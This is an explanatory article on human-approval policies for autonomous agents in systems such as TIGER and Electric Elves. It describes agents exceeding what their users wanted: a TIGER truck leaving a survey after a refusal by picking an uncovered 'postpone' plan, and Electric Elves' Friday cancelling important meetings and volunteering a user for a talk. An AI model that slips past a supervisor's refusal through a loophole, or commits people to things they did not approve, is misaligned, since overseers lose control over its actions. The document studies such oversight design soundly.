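# Policies that decide which goals an agent may adopt alone and which need human approval

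## What it means to delegate authority over an agent's goals

Autonomous agents are programs, or robots controlled by programs, that pursue goals over time without step-by-step instructions. Between about 2000 and 2010, several research groups built agents whose freedom to act depended on explicit rules, called policies, that people could change while the agents ran. Some policies determined which goals an agent could adopt alone, which it had to refer to a person first, and when it could suspend or abandon one. TIGER's agents operated simulated trucks and helicopters in disaster relief. Electric Elves and CALO handled office work. KAoS, a general system for writing and enforcing policies, governed software agents in a military coalition exercise and a robot for the space station. Kaa, an extension of KAoS, adjusted policies for mine-clearing robots.

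Delegating authority over goals differs from delegating work. A manager who asks an assistant to book a flight has delegated work. If the manager also lets the assistant decide which requests to answer, and which unfinished job to drop when something urgent comes in, the manager has delegated authority over goals.

### From a new goal to a commitment

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent shows most clearly when a program takes on a goal. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention and gave the agent three stores of information. Beliefs record the probable state of the world. Desires record the agent's objectives, which can conflict. For example, an air traffic system may aim to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximize runway use, but be unable to do all three. Intentions record the courses of action the agent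 has currently chosen. Rao and Georgeff argued that an agent needs stored intentions because it wastes effort if it reconsiders everything at each step while the world changes, but carries out plans that no longer make sense if it never reconsiders. Storing an intention lets the agent keep to a choice until something significant changes.

Suppose a hospital supply robot is bringing linen to a ward when an operating theatre asks for blood. In the version of the cycle that Myers and Morley used for TIGER (*Directing Agent Communities*, 2001), the interpreter (the program that runs the agent) first collects all new goals, such as the request for blood, and all new events, which are changes in the agent's beliefs. It then searches a library for plans that apply. Every plan has a cue, which identifies the kind of goal or event it answers, and preconditions, which must hold at that moment. For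 example, a plan that uses the lift applies only if the lift works. The interpreter selects one or more of the applicable plans and creates an intention for each. It carries out a limited number of steps of every current intention, then starts the cycle again. Rao and Georgeff's loop also has a clean-up stage, in which the agent drops whatever it has achieved and whatever has become impossible.

Here, a goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as the blood being in the operating theatre. A plan is a stored recipe for reaching a goal, with blanks that the agent fills in each time, such as which lift or cool box to use. An action is a step the agent can execute directly, such as calling the lift. A task is the unit of work that people assign. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines a task as a pair τ = (α,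 g), where α is an action and g is the state that results from it.

Until the interpreter creates an intention, the blood delivery is only a candidate goal, which the robot is considering but has not committed to. Creating the intention adopts the goal and commits the robot to a plan in the same step. A rule about goal adoption therefore has to take effect after the interpreter has found the applicable plans and before it commits to one. After that, the only decisions left are whether to postpone or abandon the goal.

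Rao and Georgeff classify BDI agents by when they abandon a commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets new beliefs overturn a commitment, and an open-minded agent lets new desires do so as well. In OASIS, their air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, the agent that sequenced arriving aircraft was single-minded. It kept to its schedule until every aircraft had landed or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it reschedule. Such a strategy determines when the agent gives up a goal, but it does not provide for a person's approval, as a rule like "Ask the ward sister before dropping a blood delivery" does.

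### Which decisions a person keeps

Myers and Morley sort an agent's decisions into three classes: whether to respond to a new goal or event, which applicable plan to choose, and how to fill in the details the plan leaves open. They define autonomy as the extent to which the agent may make these decisions on its own initiative. Authority over goals mainly concerns the first class. For example, a hospital could have a nurse approve each job and let the robot work out how to do it. Or it could let the robot accept jobs freely but have a person pick its route through a crowded ward.

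A person who approves an agent's goal may not know which actions they are authorizing. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that whoever delegates a goal also delegates at least one action that will bring it about, possibly without knowing which. They call delegation closed when the client specifies the task completely and expects only its execution, and open when the client specifies just a result or an abstract action and the agent has to work out how to achieve it. They consider some openness unavoidable because the client often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge that the job needs. They also acknowledge that the more capable an agent is of solving problems for itself, the more likely the outcome is to differ from what the client had in mind.

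Falcone and Castelfranchi's account of adoption also settles when an adopted goal ends. The agent has the goal because, and only for as long as, the other party has it. If the surgeon cancels the operation, there is no longer a reason to deliver the blood, so no separate rule about abandoning the goal is necessary. This works for goals that come from a person, but they deliberately set aside agents with goals of their own, where it is harder to say who may end a goal.

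Myers and Morley expect people to delegate freely when the work is routine and to want more control when a mistake could have severe consequences. Both conditions can arise in the same afternoon, so researchers wanted adjustable autonomy, the ability to change, while a system runs, what an agent may decide or do without a human. Adjustable autonomy was the subject of a 1999 symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where Falcone and Castelfranchi presented their paper.

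Researchers disagreed over who should adjust an agent's autonomy. In Myers and Morley's framework, only the human supervisor, the person whose approval a policy calls for, can change which goals need approval. Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents*, instead describe adjustable autonomy as the strategies an agent uses to choose whether it, a user or another agent should make a decision. When a supervisor sets the rules in advance, people can see which goals need approval, but when the agent decides case by case, they have to trust or inspect its calculation.

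### Policies and their four types

The policies themselves came from another field, the management of large computer networks. Administrators there managed hundreds of thousands of resources and needed rules for whole groups of machines and users. *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management* (Moffett and Sloman, 1994) proposed treating each policy as an object inside the system, which managers could create, query and destroy. A policy in this sense has to persist, so an order that someone carries out once, such as "Shut the door!", is not a policy. A group at Imperial College London, where Sloman worked, developed the idea through the 1990s. *Management Policy Service for Distributed Systems* (Marriott, Sloman and Yialelis, 1995) gave a notation for what a manager may do and must do, and *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000) turned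 a decade of this work into a full language.

Policies were attractive because they let people change a system's behaviour without recoding or stopping it (Damianou, Bandara and colleagues, 2002, *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches*). A supervisor of agents needs the same ability. For agents, a policy is an explicit rule, separate from the agent's task code, that governs a class of actions. Authorization policies permit or forbid those actions, while obligation policies require them or waive the requirement. If taking on a task and dropping a task count as actions, all four types of rule apply to goals.

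| Policy type | Effect | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits | The robot may take on deliveries for any nurse on its floor. |
| Negative authorization | Forbids | The robot may not drop a blood delivery that it has begun. |
| Positive obligation | Requires | When an operating theatre asks for blood, the robot must take on the delivery. |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | While a second robot is on duty, this one need not take on theatre requests. |

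The effect of a permission depends on the default. If the robot may do anything that no rule forbids, the first row of the table matters only if it overrides a wider ban. The robot needs that row to do any work for the nurses if everything is forbidden unless a rule permits it. Myers and Morley allowed everything by default because they wanted agents that mostly ran themselves. Moffett and Sloman describe an access control scheme that forbids everything by default.

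Authorization and obligation are separate, and Moffett and Sloman insist that an action needs both. In their example, one network manager has the authority to read the status of certain machines but no duty to report it, while another has the duty to report it but no authority to read it, so no report is made. The two kinds of policy can also conflict. Suppose the hospital robot, which can carry one load at a time, is halfway through a blood delivery when a second theatre asks for blood. If the new delivery has to start at once, the robot is obliged to take it on but not allowed to drop the first, so someone has to decide in advance which policy takes precedence.

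The negative obligation causes the most confusion, because "you are not obliged to" (a waiver) sounds close to "you are obliged not to" (a duty to refrain). If O(a) means "the agent must do a", the waiver is ¬O(a), the absence of a duty, and the duty to refrain is O(¬a). The waiver in the table leaves the robot free to answer the theatre if it has nothing better to do, whereas a duty to refrain would make answering a breach. If a supervisor wants to keep the robot out of theatre work but writes only a waiver, the robot may still do that work when it is otherwise idle.

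The literature also differs on what fills the fourth place. KAoS puts the waiver there, while Moffett and Sloman put a duty to refrain, a policy that deters the agent from acting. Ponder has a similar "refrain policy". A refrain policy differs from a prohibition in who enforces it. In Ponder, an access controller on the machine that receives the action enforces authorization policies, while the agent must enforce refrain policies on itself. Damianou and colleagues give the example of test engineers who must not disclose results to analysts while a test is in progress. The analysts would be glad to have the results, so a control on their side would be a poor way to prevent disclosure.

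This arrangement is harder to apply to goal adoption. When the hospital robot takes on a delivery, nothing outside the robot has changed yet, so a gatekeeper has no door or database at which to intervene. A policy on adoption therefore needs access to the agent's decision cycle. Without that access, the policy can't be enforced until the agent takes its first outward action toward the new goal, by which time it has already committed to the goal. TIGER and CALO had this access, whereas KAoS regulated actions and did not assume access to an agent's goals.

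### Two ways to write "ask a human first"

The table has no row for the rule that an agent must ask a human first, because two of the four types can express it. As an obligation to seek approval, the rule reads: when the robot considers a delivery outside its own floor, it must ask the supervisor. As a prohibition that approval lifts, it reads: the robot may not take on a delivery outside its own floor unless the supervisor has approved it. With C for the class of goals that need approval and g for a candidate goal, the two come out as

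- **Obligation:** when g becomes a candidate and g is in C, request approval for g.
- **Prohibition:** do not adopt g while g is in C and the supervisor has not approved g.

The obligation to ask for approval and the prohibition on adopting a goal without it prevent different failures, though everyday speech treats them as the same rule. A robot bound only by the obligation can ask, be told "no", and go ahead without breaking the rule. If it is bound only by the prohibition, it can drop a candidate goal without asking, and the supervisor may never learn that a ward upstairs wanted a delivery.

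The two rules also differ when the supervisor doesn't answer. The prohibition blocks the goal indefinitely, whereas the agent has already met the obligation by asking. A policy needs both rules to capture the ordinary meaning of "ask first", and it should probably also state what happens when no answer comes. TIGER's permission requirements, which made an agent get the supervisor's approval before certain actions, combined the two in a single rule.

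The prohibition and the obligation also need different kinds of enforcement. A component outside the agent can enforce the prohibition by allowing or blocking the adoption of a goal, provided it can detect the adoption. The obligation needs something that makes the agent ask for approval or asks on its behalf. Moffett and Sloman did not have to address this difficulty because they assumed that automated managers always do what an obligation requires and that only humans might refuse.

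Any such rule is also only as secure as the control over who may change it. The first example in the Ponder paper is a policy that lets network administrators load, remove, enable or disable the policies that apply to a set of switches. An agent with the same power over its own approval rule would have the authority that the rule was meant to withhold. Assessing each system built in the following decade therefore requires knowing how people specified the policy, what enforced it, and who could revise it at run time.

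## TIGER: disaster-relief agents that asked before adopting or abandoning a task

TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response) was a prototype in which a human supervisor could make simulated trucks and helicopters ask for approval before they took on, set aside or gave up a task. Karen Myers and David Morley developed it at SRI International, a research institute in California, to try out the Taskable Reactive Agent Communities (TRAC) framework. *Human Directability of Agents* (Myers and Morley, 2001) presents the framework as a way for a supervisor to define policies that influence agents while they run.

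The prototype ran in a simulation of a major hurricane in Central America. The relief team had separate organizations for logistics, repairs, medical services and intelligence, and a human commander assigned tasks to each. TIGER was the intelligence organization. Its agents surveyed roads and bridges, found out what food, water, medicine and shelter the towns needed, and reported emergencies to the rest of the team. They also had to help with evacuations and medical emergencies, so a more urgent task could come up while a truck was halfway through a survey. Myers and Morley thought the operation was too large and complex for the commander to manage every agent, but they still wanted a person to supervise how the agents used the vehicles.

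### How work reached a truck

Each truck and helicopter had its own controlling agent, and a coordinator agent stood between these agents and the supervisor. The coordinator kept a pool of requested tasks, each with a location, type, deadline and priority from 0 to 10. When a vehicle was free, the coordinator matched it with a task, taking into account the vehicle's location, whether it could fly and which roads were open. It then asked the vehicle's agent to perform the task. The agent could refuse, for instance because its current task had a higher priority. Myers and Morley attribute such refusals to differences in the agents' information, since they all work for the same community.

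In an emergency, the coordinator bypassed the pool. It picked an agent and sent it the event directly, along with the event's severity from 0 to 10 and the number of people affected. An agent could work on only one task at a time, so it then had to decide what to do about both the emergency and its current task. It chose a plan that combined some of six actions.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Do nothing about the event |
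| Register | Create a new task to deal with the event |
| Adopt | Take on a new task to deal with the event |
| Abandon | Give up the current task completely |
| Postpone | Put the current task aside while doing another |
| Transfer | Hand the current task back to the coordinator |

Ignoring, registering and adopting apply to candidate goals, while abandoning, postponing and transferring apply to goals the agent already has.

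TRAC let a person restrict all three kinds of decision an agent makes, the first of which is whether to respond to a new goal or event. TIGER's agents made this decision by choosing from a list that included a plan to ignore an emergency as well as plans for going to help. A rule about choosing plans could therefore also control whether an agent responded.

### Writing a permission requirement

One of Myers and Morley's example rules is "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3." To express such a rule formally, the supervisor needs a way to pick out a class of plans without listing each one. TRAC provides two kinds of label for this, features and roles.

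A feature is an attribute that distinguishes one plan from others that would do the same job. Of two plans for finding a route, one might have the features Optimal and Slow and the other Heuristic and Fast. A role is the part that some object plays in a plan, such as the Start or the Destination of a route. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, define a class of plans by four items:

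α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

F⁺ is the set of features a plan must have, F⁻ the set it must not have, R the roles it must contain, and φ a condition on whatever fills those roles. The paper's example is the class of survey plans that are not heuristic and whose start and destination lie in the same sector. For managing tasks, the features were the six actions in the table, and the main roles were Current-Task and New-Task.

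A permission requirement combines such a class with an agent context, which limits the situations where the rule applies. The context can contain conditions on the agent's beliefs, on the desire behind the action, and on its intentions, meaning what it is currently doing. Whenever the agent's state fits the context and it is considering a plan in the class, it needs the supervisor's approval. Myers and Morley work through a rule that protects surveys for the operations manager, which has this structure:

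| Part of the rule | Slot | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent context | Beliefs | No condition |
| Agent context | Desire | Fulfil a survey request from the operations manager |
| Agent context | Intention | No condition |
| Action that needs permission | Features | Abandon |
| Action that needs permission | Roles | Current-Task |
| Action that needs permission | Constraint | Current-Task is a survey |

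The desire slot is ambiguous. Myers and Morley define it as the high-level motivation for the action. If a truck drops a survey to reach an injured family, its motivation for dropping the survey is arguably to reach the family, so the rule would not apply in the case it seems meant for. Their 2002 paper, which deals with a different kind of rule, has a notation that would remove the ambiguity. It distinguishes the goal for which the agent is now choosing a plan, the goals above that one in the hierarchy, and any other goal the agent has. A supervisor could use this notation to state that the survey request only has to be among the agent's goals.

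TRAC also provides for consultation requirements, under which the supervisor makes the decision instead of accepting or refusing the agent's choice, as under a permission requirement. Two examples require the agent to consult the supervisor on how to respond to a failed survey and where to locate staging bases. Another version of the staging-base rule applies only while the agent is in radio contact. The rule's context includes the agent's belief that it is in contact, and the rule covers the choice of what fills the role Staging-Base. When the agent is out of radio range, it picks the site itself.

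The radio condition determines in advance what the agent does when it can't reach anyone. The survey rule has no such condition, and Myers and Morley do not specify how long a truck should wait for an answer or what it should do if none comes. A supervisor could add the same condition to the survey rule, but the truck could then abandon surveys without asking whenever it lost contact.

The 2001 prototype did not implement consultation requirements, and it applied permission requirements only to the agents that carried out tasks. A supervisor could therefore make a truck ask before it took on an emergency, but could not use such a rule to control which truck the coordinator chose.

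Myers and Morley contrast their requirements with earlier schemes that gave agents fixed levels of autonomy, often taken from an organization's structure. In TRAC the requirements could change throughout an operation.

### What the agent did after a refusal

TIGER's agents ran on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an existing BDI interpreter. Myers and Morley enforced permission requirements with special plans that control how the interpreter selects and executes other plans. The procedure has four steps:

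1. The interpreter finds the plans that apply to the new goal or event and ranks them.
2. It checks the highest-ranked plan against the permission requirements.
3. If no requirement covers the plan, the agent goes ahead. If one does, the agent asks the supervisor.
4. If the supervisor refuses, the interpreter moves to the next plan and checks that one, until it finds a plan it may use or has none left.

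The agent checks with the supervisor before it commits to a goal, so a goal the supervisor rejects never becomes an intention. The agent can't use a plan without asking or after being refused, although all this depends on its own interpreter working properly.

The following case is an illustration, not a run that Myers and Morley report. A truck is on a priority-5 survey of bridges when the coordinator passes it a medical emergency of severity 7, with 15 people hurt. The only rule in force is the one that requires permission before abandoning surveys with a priority above 3. Suppose the truck has four plans and ranks them in this order:

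| Rank | Plan | Features | Does the rule cover it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drop the survey and go to the emergency | Abandon, Adopt | Yes | The supervisor refuses |
| 2 | Put the survey aside and go to the emergency | Postpone, Adopt | No | The truck goes |
| 3 | Continue the survey and register the emergency as a new task | Register | No | Not reached |
| 4 | Continue the survey and ignore the emergency | Ignore | No | Not reached |

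The truck leaves the survey even though the supervisor has refused. This breaks no rule, because the requirement covers plans with the feature Abandon and the second plan has the feature Postpone. TRAC permits anything that no requirement covers, so the truck doesn't need permission for the second plan.

Whether this is a good result depends on why the supervisor refused. If the worry was that nobody would ever finish the survey, postponing it is a sensible compromise, and the procedure reached it without taking more of the supervisor's time. But if a supply convoy needs to know by nightfall which bridges are standing, a postponed survey may be as useless as an abandoned one. The supervisor answered a question about one plan, and the procedure gives them no information about which plan the truck will try next.

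The supervisor could close the gap by writing separate requirements for abandoning, postponing and transferring. A single rule that listed all three in F⁺ would cover only plans that did all three at once. But with separate rules, the same emergency could produce three questions in a row. A shorter solution is to require permission to adopt anything while the truck is on a survey with a priority above 3. That covers both plans for leaving in the illustration, but it doesn't stop the truck from dropping a survey that is going badly when there is nothing new to adopt. Myers and Morley expect agents to decide when to drop tasks that are making poor progress in favour of more promising ones, so a supervisor has to consider why an agent might leave a task as well as what it might leave for.

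The order of the plans can also keep the agent from asking the supervisor. Suppose the rule instead requires permission to adopt emergencies, and the truck's top-ranked plan is to ignore this one. No rule covers ignoring, so the truck drives on without asking. A supervisor who wants to hear about every serious emergency needs a requirement on the feature Ignore, such as "ask before ignoring a medical emergency". This rule is possible only because TIGER treats declining a goal as an action with its own label. The supervisor could also request automatic reports of events such as medical emergencies, but a report doesn't delay the agent's decision.

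### Preferences about which tasks to take on

Permission requirements involve a person in individual decisions, while strategy preference, TRAC's other main form of control, lets the supervisor state in advance how agents should decide for themselves. One example limits helicopters to surveying sectors that will probably be inaccessible to trucks for more than a week. Another recommends contacting nongovernmental organizations before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast.

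Some of these preferences directly concern adopting goals. One that Myers and Morley set out in full recommends responding to a medical emergency if it affects more than ten people and its severity exceeds the priority of the current task. Like a permission requirement, the rule has a context, which here is a medical emergency that meets both conditions. It also has a response, with the modality "should", the feature Adopt, and a constraint that the new task's priority equals the emergency's severity.

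In the illustration, 15 people are hurt and the emergency's severity of 7 is higher than the current task's priority of 5, so the rule favours both plans for going to the emergency. The new task receives priority 7. If another emergency, of severity 6, comes in on the way, the rule does not recommend responding to it, because 6 is lower than 7.

Guidance worded with "should" is weaker than an obligation. Myers and Morley treat it as a preference among the plans that apply, and they note that a shortage of resources may prevent the agent from following it. The interpreter uses this guidance to rank the plans, but permission requirements still apply to whichever plan ranks highest. A supervisor can therefore recommend that trucks respond to emergencies and still refuse when a particular truck asks to drop its survey.

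Preferences can only choose among plans already in the agent's library. Myers and Morley contrast this with much of the work on managing distributed systems, where a policy can specify new behaviour. They found this attractive because it would extend what agents could do at run time, but warned that it would need careful control to avoid creating incorrect or dangerous capabilities.

The prototype also handled guidance only for individual agents. A rule such as "keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations" limits how many agents may take on other work at once, so an agent can't follow it without knowing what the others are doing. Myers and Morley left this coordination to future work.

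### When two preferences disagree

A supervisor who adds preferences during a busy operation may end up with contradictory ones. Myers and Morley call it a direct conflict when one rule recommends a plan and another recommends against it. In 2001 they handled direct conflicts by ordering the rules, and the agent used that order to choose which recommendation to follow.

Indirect conflicts are harder. The recommendations are compatible when the agent chooses, but the plans later interfere with each other and can even block each other completely. For example, one rule might favour taking on a delivery and another an evacuation, and both might turn out to need the same fuel. TIGER did not detect such conflicts in 2001, and Myers and Morley set them aside again in their 2002 paper because predicting how plans will interfere was still an open research problem.

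They also state in 2002 that rules about autonomy cannot conflict. They don't explain why, but the reason is probably the form of the rules. Each permission requirement adds a case in which the agent must ask, and no rule in TRAC waives a requirement. If two requirements cover the same plan, the agent needs approval under both, and a single answer can settle both. As a result, a supervisor can't write an exception as a separate rule. "Ask before abandoning surveys, except on the coast" has to be one requirement with the exception among its conditions.

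For preferences, the 2002 paper replaces the simple ordering with weights. Myers and Morley start from a strict interpretation in which guidance removes every plan that violates it. Under that interpretation, two contradictory rules can leave the agent with no plan at all. They therefore give each rule q a priority and score each plan p by adding the priorities of the rules it satisfies, Q⁺, and subtracting those of the rules it violates, Q⁻:

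GRanking(p) = Σ GPriority(q) for q in Q⁺ − Σ GPriority(q) for q in Q⁻

Suppose "adopt large medical emergencies" has priority 5 and "do not interrupt a survey" has priority 3. Going to the emergency scores 5 − 3 = 2 and staying scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the truck goes. If the supervisor adds "do not leave your sector", also with priority 3, and the emergency is in the next sector, going scores 5 − 6 = −1 and staying scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the truck stays. The two lower-priority rules together outweigh the most important one, which couldn't happen if the agent always followed the highest-priority rule. The weights let an agent act sensibly when it can't satisfy everyone's wishes, but they make it harder for a supervisor to predict the effect of adding a rule.

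### Interrupting a task to follow a preference

The 2002 paper also describes a case where the supervisor's rules are consistent with each other but the agent is too busy to follow them. The supervisor has asked agents to adopt medical emergencies that involve more than five people, and one arises when every vehicle is in use. The agent can't use the plan for responding immediately because it requires a free vehicle. Under the strict interpretation, the supervisor's preference also rules out ignoring the emergency. Myers and Morley argue that the supervisor clearly expects a response, and they call this a situated conflict because it depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

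In discussing the example, they write that the plan for a delayed response also needs a free vehicle, but in their listing it applies when the vehicle is busy. The plan puts the new task in a queue and has both the Adopt and Delay features. A busy truck using that plan could therefore satisfy "adopt medical emergencies" by queuing the emergency behind its survey. A supervisor who wants the truck to leave at once would have to exclude the Delay feature.

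To resolve the conflict, the agent combines the plan it cannot yet use with another that frees the vehicle. In TIGER, the agent could free a vehicle by pausing its current task for later or by ending the task and marking it as ignored. The agent then compares the combined plans with its other options. The combined plans' features show what would happen to the old task, so the supervisor's preferences can favour pausing over ending.

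An agent that abandons a task may have to clean up after itself. For example, a truck that has picked up supplies for one town may have to drop them at a local depot so that another agent can deliver them. It can't return to its state before the task, as a database can after a failed transaction. Myers and Morley wrote TIGER's clean-up procedures by hand, which was manageable because each task had fewer than five subtasks and the tasks did not affect one another.

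An agent considered interrupting its task only if three conditions held:

- The task was not nearly complete, judged by the expected time remaining.
- The new task's priority was at least as high as the old one's.
- At least one of the supervisor's current preferences recommended the combined plan.

The third condition kept the supervisor involved, since a truck would interrupt its work this way only if a standing preference supported it. But the supervisor did not set the other two. Myers and Morley considered asking a person to decide every such case but noted that this could become a burden where conflicts were frequent. They preferred policies that would settle the predictable cases and refer the rest to the supervisor. One such policy would allow interruptions only when the new task has a higher priority and the cost of recovery is below 0.5. In 2002 TIGER did not yet have these policies,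 and its agents still used the fixed conditions, so the supervisor could not change some of the rules for dropping a task.

A supervisor's permission requirement covers a plan only if whoever labeled the plan used the same terms as the requirement. The interrupting plans in the 2002 examples have the features DelayCurrent and DropCurrent, whereas the 2001 requirements refer to Postpone and Abandon. If someone added the new plans to an agent without updating its requirements, "ask before abandoning a survey" would not cover a plan that abandoned a survey but labeled that act only as DropCurrent.

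### Evaluation and later work at SRI

Myers and Morley reported no measured evaluation of TIGER. They wrote in 2001 that the system "already demonstrates the value of directability technology", but that paper contains no trial with supervisors, no count of how often agents asked for permission, and no comparison with agents without permission rules. Their 2002 paper describes how the conflict methods work in TIGER and also includes no experiments. The prototype is good evidence that an interpreter can check permission before an agent adopts or abandons a task. It does not show whether a person under pressure would write the right requirements, or would notice that a truck had postponed a task they had forbidden it to abandon.

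SRI carried the approach into later systems. *The SPARK Agent Framework* (Morley and Myers, 2004) introduced a successor architecture for BDI agents. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) proposed a single mechanism that an assistant following its user's advice could use to adopt goals and revise commitments.

In their 2001 paper, Myers and Morley also suggested that an agent might start a discussion with its supervisor when following the supervisor's guidance would interfere with the agent's current goals. Two years later, Myers co-authored the position paper by Maheswaran and colleagues, which presented a user-based approach to adjustable autonomy alongside an agent-based one.

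## Electric Elves: office agents that calculated when to hand a decision to a person

Electric Elves, a system of office agents at the University of Southern California, took the agent-based approach. Each agent calculated whether it was worth waiting for its user to decide, rather than following a list of decisions that needed a person's approval. Users could add a few hard rules that overrode the calculation.

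*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) reports that the agents began running at the university's Information Sciences Institute on June 1, 2000. Each user had an agent called Friday, named after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user through their calendar, a GPS device and their computer activity. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday could delay or cancel it, tell the others to start, or ask the user what to do. Friday also ordered lunch and could volunteer its user to speak at the weekly research meeting.

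Friday adopted a commitment when it volunteered a user, postponed one when it delayed a meeting, and abandoned one when it cancelled a meeting. These commitments belonged to the user and the team, and Friday's job of representing its user stayed the same. The calculation therefore governed what Friday could commit a person to, not which goals Friday itself took on.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000. The agents ran continuously and monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled or fell through, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes on their own. Chalupsky and colleagues report different totals, with 1128 meetings monitored and 285 rescheduled, 230 of them automatically. Neither paper explains the difference,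 but both report that the agents often acted alone and that people often intervened.

### What went wrong when the agents learned from their users

*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes the first version, which learned from each user which decisions to make alone and did not calculate costs. When there was a problem with a meeting, Friday suggested a remedy in a dialog box, where the user could also choose whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. A learning program used these answers to build two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One predicted the user's preferred remedy from 11 attributes, such as the meeting's location and the number of people attending. The other used 12 attributes to predict whether the user wanted to be consulted.

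Five people tried this version for two weeks, and the paper gives results for two of them. One user's agent stopped making errors after ten meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user chose a different remedy almost every time, so the agent kept guessing wrong and the user kept control of every decision. Both users seem to have delegated sensibly, though the results cover only 30 decisions.

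The trees determined who should make a decision, but not what Friday should do if that person didn't answer. When Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no word from it. The researchers then had Friday decide for itself after five minutes without a reply. They ran the system continuously with this time limit, and Scerri and colleagues list four failures that followed.

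| What Friday did | Cause |
|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | It had generalized too far from a few examples |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced it to choose, and it chose wrongly |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It applied a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give | It had generalized too far, and the time limit made it act |

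The time limit covered a case that TIGER's permission requirements did not, a person who never answers, but it worked badly. Friday asked only when it had learned that the user wanted to make the decision, so when time ran out, it took over exactly the decisions that users had tried to keep. More training examples might have produced better rules, but the researchers thought this would take a very large number of them, so they had the agent weigh the downsides explicitly instead.

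### How a transfer-of-control strategy works

The redesign replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that sets out who holds the decision and for how long. In the notation of Scerri and colleagues, H(5) means that the human has up to five minutes to decide, A means that the agent decides, and D means that the agent changes an arrangement with the team, usually by putting off a deadline. The early version's time limit was therefore the strategy H(5)A. A longer strategy, H(5) D H(10) A, works as follows:

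1. Friday asks the user whether they will attend and waits up to five minutes.
2. If no answer comes, Friday tells the other participants that the meeting will start 15 minutes late.
3. The user still holds the decision and has another ten minutes to answer.
4. If there is still no answer, Friday takes the decision back and makes it.

The sequence ends as soon as someone decides. Delaying the meeting inconveniences the other participants, but it gives the user more time without leaving everyone in the meeting room uninformed.

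To compare strategies, the agent needs four estimates: how good each party's decision would probably be, how likely each is to respond at a given moment, how much it costs the team to wait, and what a delay costs and gains. Without a delay, the expected utility of a strategy, meaning its average value over all the possible outcomes, is

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of a decision by whoever has control at that time, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until then. A delay has its own penalty but slows the growth of W.

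An example with invented numbers shows how the estimates interact. A meeting is due to start and the user is missing. The user's decision is worth 10 points to the team, and Friday's is worth 4 on average because it sometimes guesses wrong. Waiting loses the team 2 points in total if the decision comes after five minutes, 8 if after ten and 20 if later. In each five-minute period, the user has a 50% chance of replying, and replies arrive at the end of the period. Delaying the meeting loses 1 point and prevents any further loss from waiting for the next five minutes.

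- **Ask, then decide after five minutes:** 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 5
- **Ask, delay the meeting, wait five more minutes, then decide:** 0.5 × (10 − 2) + 0.25 × (10 − 3) + 0.25 × (4 − 3) = 6

The table adds two more strategies and two more situations. In one situation, a mistake by Friday would be serious, so its own decision is worth −10. In the other, the user has only a 10% chance of replying in each period.

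| Strategy (invented numbers) | Routine meeting | Serious if Friday is wrong | User rarely replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Friday decides at once | 4 | −10 | **4** |
| H: wait for the user indefinitely | 2 | 2 | −7.1 |
| H(5)A: five-minute limit | 5 | −2 | 2.6 |
| H(5) D H(5) A: limit with a delay | **6** | **2.5** | 2.2 |

The five-minute limit does fairly well for a routine meeting and badly when a mistake would be serious. This matches Scerri and colleagues' diagnosis of the early version, that H(5)A works when the agent decides about as well as the user but does very poorly when the user's decision is ten times as good. In the last column, Friday's judgment is no better than it was for the routine meeting, but it should decide at once, solely because the user is slow to reply.

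Scerri and colleagues also worked out that an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the gain in quality from having the user decide. If that harm grows at a constant rate and the user's chance of replying stays the same from moment to moment, an agent that has asked should keep waiting. They proved that no single strategy, and no fixed number of delays, is best in every situation.

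### Working out the best action for every situation

A strategy fixed in advance can go out of date when the user walks back to their desk or the meeting moves. Friday therefore used a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which actions have uncertain results. It specifies the possible situations, called states; the actions available in each; the probability that an action leads from one state to another; and the reward or penalty for each step. Because these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, the state has to include anything in the past that still matters, such as how often Friday has already delayed the meeting.

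A standard algorithm, value iteration, finds the best action in each state. It first scores every state by its immediate reward, then repeatedly revises each score to account for the states that could follow. The result is a table with one recommended action per state. Mathematicians also call this table a policy, although the algorithm computes it and nobody writes it as a rule.

For a single meeting, the table covered 2800 states, which combined details such as the user's location, the time left before the meeting and any reply from the user. The costs depended on how many people were attending, how late the user would be and how Friday contacted them, since a message to a phone cost more than a dialog box on a workstation. The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at a workstation and an hour on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer. Users needed about two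 days to decide whether to give a presentation. The researchers also gave a fourth delay of the same meeting an infinite cost, so Friday could never delay a meeting more than three times.

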